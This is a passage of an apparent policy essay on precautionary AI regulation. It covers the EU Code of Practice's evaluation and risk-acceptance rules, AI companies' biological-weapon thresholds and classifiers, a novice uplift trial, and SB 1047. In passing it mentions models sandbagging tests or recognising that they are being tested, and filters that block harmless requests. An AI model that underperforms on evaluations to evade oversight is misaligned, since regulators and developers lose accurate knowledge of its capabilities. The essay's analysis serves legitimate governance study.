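Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art". For cyber offence, these could include attempts to break into simulated company networks and uplift studies in which people attempt attacks with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers look for unexpected behaviour as well as scoring the model on tasks chosen beforehand. Open-ended testing is the chapter's main way of dealing with ignorance in Stirling's sense, although testers can explore only a small part of what a general-purpose model might do.

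Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and give it the kinds of tools it is likely to have in normal use. They must also use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, although there is no established way to correct for a model recognising that it is being tested.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to a model the developer can already treat as safe. If the developer searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators, it may continue without them, but it must treat their absence as additional uncertainty when judging the risk. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. EFSA's review of neonicotinoids took much longer, and the manufacturers still complained that it was too short.

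### Modelling and estimating the risk

A test score doesn't show how much harm to expect. Measure 3.3 therefore requires developers to model the paths from a capability to a harm, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the harm's probability and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers have applied to cyberattacks. They divide the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts then estimate how a model with given benchmark scores would change each quantity.

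Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, and each attack has five steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The chance that an attack succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, so about 31 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. If each successful attack causes 200,000 euros of damage, the expected loss is about 6.3 million euros a year.

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole attack | Expected loss per year |
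|---|---|---|
| 50% (without the model) | 3.1% | €6.3 million |
| 60% | 7.8% | €15.6 million |
| 65% | 11.6% | €23.2 million |

The difference between 60% and 65% is small for a number that experts have to guess, but it raises the estimated loss by about half.

The estimate also depends on whether the steps' success rates vary together. Suppose experts think that each step's success rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, which averages 60%. If the rates vary independently, the average success rate of the whole attack is still 7.8%. If all five are high together or low together, it is 16.9%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the connections quickly becomes laborious, because going from five quantities to ten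 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern legislators have not happened. Developers cannot wait for such events before validating their risk models, because the models are meant to help prevent them. A single company therefore also faces the evidence dilemma when it assesses its own risks.

Even for ordinary cyberattacks, databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an attack involved AI. To measure uplift, researchers also need to know how well attackers would do without AI, which will become harder to establish as more attackers use it.

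Jackson and colleagues draw partly on a workshop with 22 experts, where the discussion suggested that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The chapter requires developers to use their estimates in that decision.

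The chapter doesn't require the estimate to contain numbers. A developer may describe the risk as "moderate", or combine "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". This avoids false precision but can hide important differences. A developer could reasonably call both a 0.01% and a 1% yearly probability "unlikely", even though only the higher one justified the proposed rule in the first section's example.

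### Limits that the developer sets

The developer next compares the results with its acceptance criteria, the stated conditions under which it treats a risk as low enough to proceed. For the four listed risks, Measure 4.1 requires these criteria to include measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For instance, a developer might define a tier as the ability to take over a simulated company network without human help in more than 20% of attempts, and commit to releasing a model that reaches it only to vetted defenders.

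A capability tier is a proxy threshold, though it is more directly related to the danger than training compute. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability tiers usually leave out conditions outside the model. For example, if companies fixed flaws in their software faster, the risk could fall while the model stayed in the same tier.

The developer must justify why its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks combined, at an acceptable level. The chapter does not define "acceptable" or provide a method for adding a cyber risk to a risk of manipulation.

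CSET considers it critical that developers set their tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk to suit a particular release. The tiers are part of a written framework, which the developer must approve at least two weeks before it releases the model. The developer can revise the framework later, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It can therefore still relax a limit under commercial pressure, but the regulator will be able to see that it did.

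### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, the gap a developer keeps between its results and its limit to allow for error. The size of the margin only has to be "appropriate", but it must account for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail.

The number of attempts in a test shows why a margin is necessary. Suppose that testers give a model ten attempts to take over the simulated network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, testers set that probability to 5%:

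(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 attempts, the result is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

Ten failures do not establish that the model is below the 20% tier, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A hundred failures would be enough at the chosen level of confidence. But even if the true rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

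This calculation accounts only for chance, and extra attempts do not help if the test is too weak. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Suppose better tools would double the success rate and further training after release would double it again. With 100 failures, the highest success rate compatible with the test results would rise from 3% to 12%, still below the 20% tier. With 30 failures, it would rise from 9.5% to 38%, and the developer could no longer claim to be below the limit.

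The two doublings are guesses, and the chapter provides no method for choosing such factors. It does mention considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer could check how far its earlier models eventually exceeded their pre-release scores and base the margin on that. This seems the most promising approach, although the next model may improve in a different way.

The chapter's glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show that a test is sound, but it sets no minimum. Realistic tests are often slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to run few of them. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out a safety margin when they apply their capability thresholds.

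### Going ahead, and when to reconsider

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This is a substantive duty, unlike most of Article 55, and it also covers models that a signatory uses only internally. If the cyber risk is too high, the signatory must take measures such as blocking dangerous requests, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

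The developer explains its decision in a report, which the AI Office generally has to receive by the time the model reaches the market. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. In the cyber example, the developer might list a new software tool doubling the model's success rate on the simulated network, or attackers finding a reliable way around its filters. If one of these conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report within a reasonable time. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

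The duty to list such conditions in advance is one of the chapter's better ideas. The Commission's guidelines of 2000 made precautionary restrictions provisional, whereas the chapter makes the decision to release a model provisional and requires the developer to specify what evidence would change it. However, the developer chooses the conditions and can make them so extreme that they are unlikely ever to occur.

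Developers could justify their risk limits with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies with well-understood hazards. Ziosi and colleagues have a broader concern that, because a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, a persuasive one may create a false sense of safety.

### "State of the art" and other open terms

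Samwald and colleagues could not specify the best tests for models that did not exist yet, so the chapter relies on terms whose content changes as knowledge grows. It defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak evaluation by showing that its competitors' evaluations are just as weak.

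German law on older technologies provides a precedent. It distinguishes between the generally recognised rules of technology, which most practitioners accept, and the state of technology, which is the leading edge even if few companies have reached it. Nuclear plants must meet a stricter standard, the state of science and technology, which includes every precaution that current science considers necessary, even if engineers cannot yet build it. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a fast breeder reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld this open wording, partly because fixed rules could hold back safety as knowledge advanced. The court also said that authorities may not license a plant if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible.

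The Code's "state of the art" is closer to the state of technology. If the best available method for modelling cyber risk is poor, a developer may use it and proceed, as long as the developer allows for the uncertainty and still judges the risk acceptable. Under the nuclear standard, the lack of an adequate method could be a reason to refuse permission.

The term also assumes that experts can identify the forefront. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it is. Until they agree, a developer can choose among several competing proposals. The developer must keep a justification of its choice for the AI Office, so the outcome of a dispute would probably depend on how reasonable that justification was.

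An advantage of the term "state of the art" is that it can tighten a developer's duties without a change in the law. Under Measure 7.6, for example, if researchers publish a much better way to test hacking skills, that may be a reason to update the report on a model already on sale.

The chapter uses "appropriate" throughout and defines it. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. This excludes measures that are only for show, but the developer initially decides how many scenarios or how large a safety margin that purpose requires.

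The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits the duty to dangers that a careful developer could have anticipated. On its own, this limit would reward developers for not looking for dangers. The chapter counters that incentive by requiring open-ended tests, reviews of past incidents and monitoring after release, which widen the range of dangers a developer can reasonably foresee.

In recital (g) of the chapter, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks when scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. They therefore accept that they should consider where current rates of model adoption and improvement would lead. For example, if a developer's last three models completed 2%, 8% and 25% of a set of hacking tasks, the developer should treat cyber offence as a serious risk before a model can complete most of them.

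The recital applies these extrapolations only to identifying risks, not to deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It also has less force than a commitment. The chapter does require developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can prepare safeguards in advance, although the estimates may be wrong.

Regulators and courts will have to settle what many of these terms require. Under Recital (i), they should interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical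 industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. The report appeared more than 15 months after the Code. Commitment 8 is among the more concrete parts of the chapter, so a similar checklist for "acceptable" will probably be harder to produce.

### Who should set the limit

In other dangerous industries, regulators decide how much risk companies may impose on the public. Ziosi, who helped to draft the chapter, and colleagues compare frontier AI with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

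AI developers face commercial pressure to be less cautious. In 2025, CSET cited assessments in which almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept. The Code requires signatories to define this, which is an improvement, but outsiders may not be able to check the result because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

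Another danger is that limits can drift. Many developers measure marginal risk, often against a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no single step looks large. The Code itself uses a moving baseline in one place. Developers are exempt from its commitment to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible for a single model, but it means that one company can lower the security requirements for others by publishing a powerful model.

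Defenders of the Code can reply that any limit fixed in law today would be arbitrary. The aviation figure is useful because engineers can show that an aircraft meets it. They calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and from the backup systems, because showing it by flying alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, by the rule of three. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so nobody could show whether a model met a legal limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A legal limit on a benchmark score would be easy to check, but it would reward sandbagging, and the benchmark could soon become outdated.

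This reply is a convincing argument against a single legal number for acceptable risk, but a less convincing one for leaving everything else to developers. The Commission could set a minimum number of attempts for important tests, a common level of confidence, or shared definitions of the tiers for cyber offence. These choices would also be somewhat arbitrary, like the statisticians' 95%, but they would make developers' claims comparable. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies now apply their thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to understand the risks and the decisions behind a release.

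Better science would not settle who can legitimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The court in *Pfizer* left that decision to politicians rather than scientists. Under the Code, AI companies make it first, although they, like scientists, have no democratic legitimacy. The Commission can challenge their decision afterwards with its powers under the Act, but it would have to argue that a risk was too high without a legal definition of acceptable risk.

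## Biological weapons and the rule of acting when a risk cannot be ruled out

AI companies set their own risk limits before the Code of Practice required them to, and had to apply the limits for biological weapons while their tests were inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards, although neither had established that its model could help a novice make such a weapon. A later randomised trial of a related kind of help in a laboratory was also inconclusive.

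### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments to have stated safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. GovAI notes that company frameworks like these became a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

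People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on an if-then commitment. Someone who expects that models will never help anyone build a weapon can accept it, because they expect never to have to act on it. But the commitment works only if testers can tell when a model has reached the threshold that triggers it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the company's threshold at the time as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the threshold for "High" capability as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully". Both thresholds concern how much a model helps people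 (uplift), whereas most tests measure what a model can do alone.

### Two precautionary decisions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold. It explained that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sufficiently far below the threshold, but Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company cannot rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution".

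The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, repeated assistance because its advisers thought most of the danger came from that kind of help, not from single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also added monitoring, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security controls against theft of the model.

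OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. The test results were mixed.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
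| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Better than earlier models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Above the 63% of a strong PhD-level expert, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
| Ten questions that require a thorough literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to be most helpful to people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. It still made mistakes that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

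OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. But its previous models had already been close, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if none looked important on its own. This reasoning is a good answer to the problem of limits that drift from one release to the next. OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way in August, in almost the same words.

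### Where the burden of proof falls

In 2025, Anthropic's policy applied the stricter safeguards to any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold to go without those safeguards.

| State of the evidence | Safeguards required once danger is shown | Safeguards required unless danger is ruled out |
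|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | No | No |
| The evidence is inconclusive | No | Yes |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Yes | Yes |

The two rules differ only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for both Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. OSHA lost in court when it tried to apply a similar rule to benzene, because Congress had not given it that power. A company, however, needs no statute to place the burden of proof on itself. The companies' concern would probably also have passed the *Pfizer* test, since it rested on test results and expert opinions.

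The burden was bearable partly because failing to meet it had moderate consequences. Both companies still released their products, with filters and extra security. A ban based on the same trigger would have been far harsher. An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that each company decides for itself whether it has met the burden.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Anthropic also gave a more practical reason for acting. It expected its first attempt at the safeguards to have faults, and wanted to find and fix them before it needed the safeguards.

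### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers switched off. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

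The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

Other results tended to favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

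Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

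Their records suggest why strong test scores did not lead to more success. On the most technical task, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

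One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### What a null result can show

A trial can find no significant difference either because there is none or because the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned theirs assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the rates they actually observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

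The interval for a typical task can be set against the companies' thresholds, if someone first decides how much help counts as "significant".

| Help that counts as significant | Does the interval establish it? | Does the interval rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in success | No | No |
| At least 1.5 times the success rate | No | No |
| At least twice the success rate | No | No |
| At least three times the success rate | No | Yes |

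If significant help means doubling the success rate, the trial neither proves nor rules it out, so whether safeguards are required depends on the burden of proof. A company that must have safeguards unless it can rule out the danger has to keep them, while a regulator that must first prove the danger cannot impose them. The trial does provide good evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold increase, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

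The result is much weaker evidence about other people and other models. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they might gain more than novices did, as OpenAI's testers expected. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many real attackers whatever help they had. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and later users may have better models and more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

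Trials also take time. The results of this one came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A larger trial would probably take longer, so a company that waited for such evidence would usually learn about a model it had already replaced.

### Marginal risk

Even an exact figure for uplift would not show how dangerous a model is, because multiplying a tiny risk by 1.42 still gives a tiny risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it.

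Suppose that ten people a year try to cause an outbreak, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly probability of an outbreak is then about 0.1%. Suppose also that an outbreak would cost 100 billion euros and, as a considerable simplification, that the trial's uplift figures apply to a whole attack.

| Uplift | Yearly probability of an outbreak | Part added by AI models | Expected added loss per year |
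|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.074% | −0.026% | −€26 million |
| 1.00 | 0.100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.42 | 0.142% | 0.042% | €42 million |
| 2.62 | 0.262% | 0.162% | €162 million |

Safeguards on AI models can remove only the risk that the models add. Safeguards costing 100 million euros a year are worth it at the top of the interval but not at the middle estimate. At the bottom, the models make society slightly safer because their wrong answers mislead would-be attackers. With 100 attackers instead of ten, the safeguards would also be worth the cost at the middle estimate, but no laboratory trial can measure the number of attackers.

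The size of the marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. In 2025 Anthropic aimed its safeguards at help that went beyond what was possible without language models. A developer can instead compare its model with other companies' models. Suppose that five companies offer equally helpful models. If one company withdraws its model, attackers can use the other four, so each company can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together have raised the probability of an outbreak from 0.1% to 0.142%.

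### The commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, mainly because of a similar argument about competitors. The original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

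Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer makes this promise without regard to what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it would wait until it could match them. For now, Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it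 could double the pace of AI progress, so a model that crossed a biological threshold would not by itself trigger a delay.

In April Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Any company is free to do so, and the clarification contains no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments.

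The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company would not remove the other models from the market. But every leading developer could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, none would pause. The policy partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, may be a further check, but it leaves open whether a competitor's conduct can make a risk acceptable.

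### CB-1 and CB-2

The 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February, the policy described this threshold as significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

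For CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 safeguards. When it introduced them in 2025, it said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Like the EU's ban on virginiamycin, they began as a provisional measure and have become a lasting one. For CB-2, Anthropic would extend safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and would probably require much stronger protection against theft, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

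In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That finding sounds close to February's wording of CB-2, but Anthropic had changed the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, to meet it, a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that tracks the danger better. That may be true, and Mythos 5 might have stayed below the old threshold anyway, since that also required potential damage far beyond COVID-19.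 But the new threshold is harder to meet, because replacing the world's best experts takes more capability than helping a team of experts.

In July, Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, relying largely on the judgement of a few experts. Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, but many no longer distinguish between the best models. The evidence on CB-2 is therefore weaker than the evidence on novices, although the possible harm is greater.

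### What precaution costs

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Anthropic calls these errors inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, notes that Anthropic warned the precautions on Fable 5, the public version, could inappropriately hinder its performance.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless questions. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from people planning an attack, and the filter blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It stops nine or ten dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones, which is more than 500 mistakes for each success. Most of the people affected would be students, doctors and researchers, some working on vaccines or treatments.

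Anthropic exempts some vetted users from parts of the filtering, which reduces this problem. But the exemptions are for organisations that it has an established relationship with and whose legitimacy and security it has checked, so a large institute can qualify more easily than a student or a small laboratory.

The argument for the safeguards is that these drawbacks are mostly small and reversible, while an outbreak would be neither. A researcher whose question is blocked can rephrase it, consult a colleague or apply for an exemption. The argument seems convincing for narrow filters, even if the true uplift is near the middle of the trial's interval. It would be less convincing for withholding a model from everyone, because that could also do great harm to medicine.

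Revising thresholds as models approach them is harder to defend. Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before releasing Mythos 5. It had made a similar change in May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model.

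This timing could be innocent, since people often discover that a rule is badly worded only when they have to apply it, and Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient. A company could reduce suspicion by judging each model under the wording in force when its training began and applying any new wording starting with the next model.

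## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the dispute over how much evidence a law needs

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own biological safeguards and can revise them. In 2024 California's legislature tried to make such commitments legally binding. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which both houses passed at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the argument was about whether there was enough evidence of danger to justify the bill, and the participants disagreed about what would count as enough.

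### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than 100 million dollars at market prices. It also covered new versions of such a model if their further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation. A dangerous model that was cheap to train would therefore not have been covered.

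The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if its conduct would be a crime involving at least gross negligence had a person done it
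- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

This is far more specific than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, although the bill did not define "mass casualties". The bill also incorporated the idea of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. Most of these were process duties. The main substantive duty was a ban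 on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would not have needed the state's approval before a release.

An early version of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, asked developers to determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. That would have been hard for a frontier model that did not exist yet. The final bill instead required reasonable care, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that this standard did not require anyone to prove anything in advance or prevent every harm.

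### Leaving the science to a later court

Reasonable care is the standard that courts apply in negligence cases. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of SB 1047. The bill would have added specific duties for frontier developers and allowed the Attorney General to sue over violations.

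American courts consider what is customary in an industry when they decide what care is reasonable, but a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it did what everyone else did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, give the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but the court still found a lack of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for want of it. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the reasoning as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if

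B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss.

Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that would cost 200 million euros a year and prevent an accident costing 100 billion. Under Hand's formula, the developer is careless if the yearly probability of the accident exceeds 0.2%. The experts in the first section's example could not say whether the probability was that high. The bill would have let the legislature act without answering that question, but a judge or jury would have had to answer it later, with expert witnesses on both sides.

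The court, unlike the legislature, would know that an accident had happened. If the yearly probability of an accident was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, a single accident raises the chance that it was 1% from 50% to 99%. But the legal test is what a careful developer could have known beforehand, when the two probabilities were still equally likely. Jurors may find it hard to ignore what they learned from the accident.

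SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed a good protocol and still been found to have taken too little care.

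The bill would also have let the Attorney General ask for a court order before any harm occurred. The court would then have had no more evidence than the legislature, and the Attorney General would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. OSHA was in a similar position with benzene, except that it had data on workers who had died.

Financial penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage needed to count as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, but few companies could pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives them too little reason to prevent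 the worst outcomes.

### The letters and the veto

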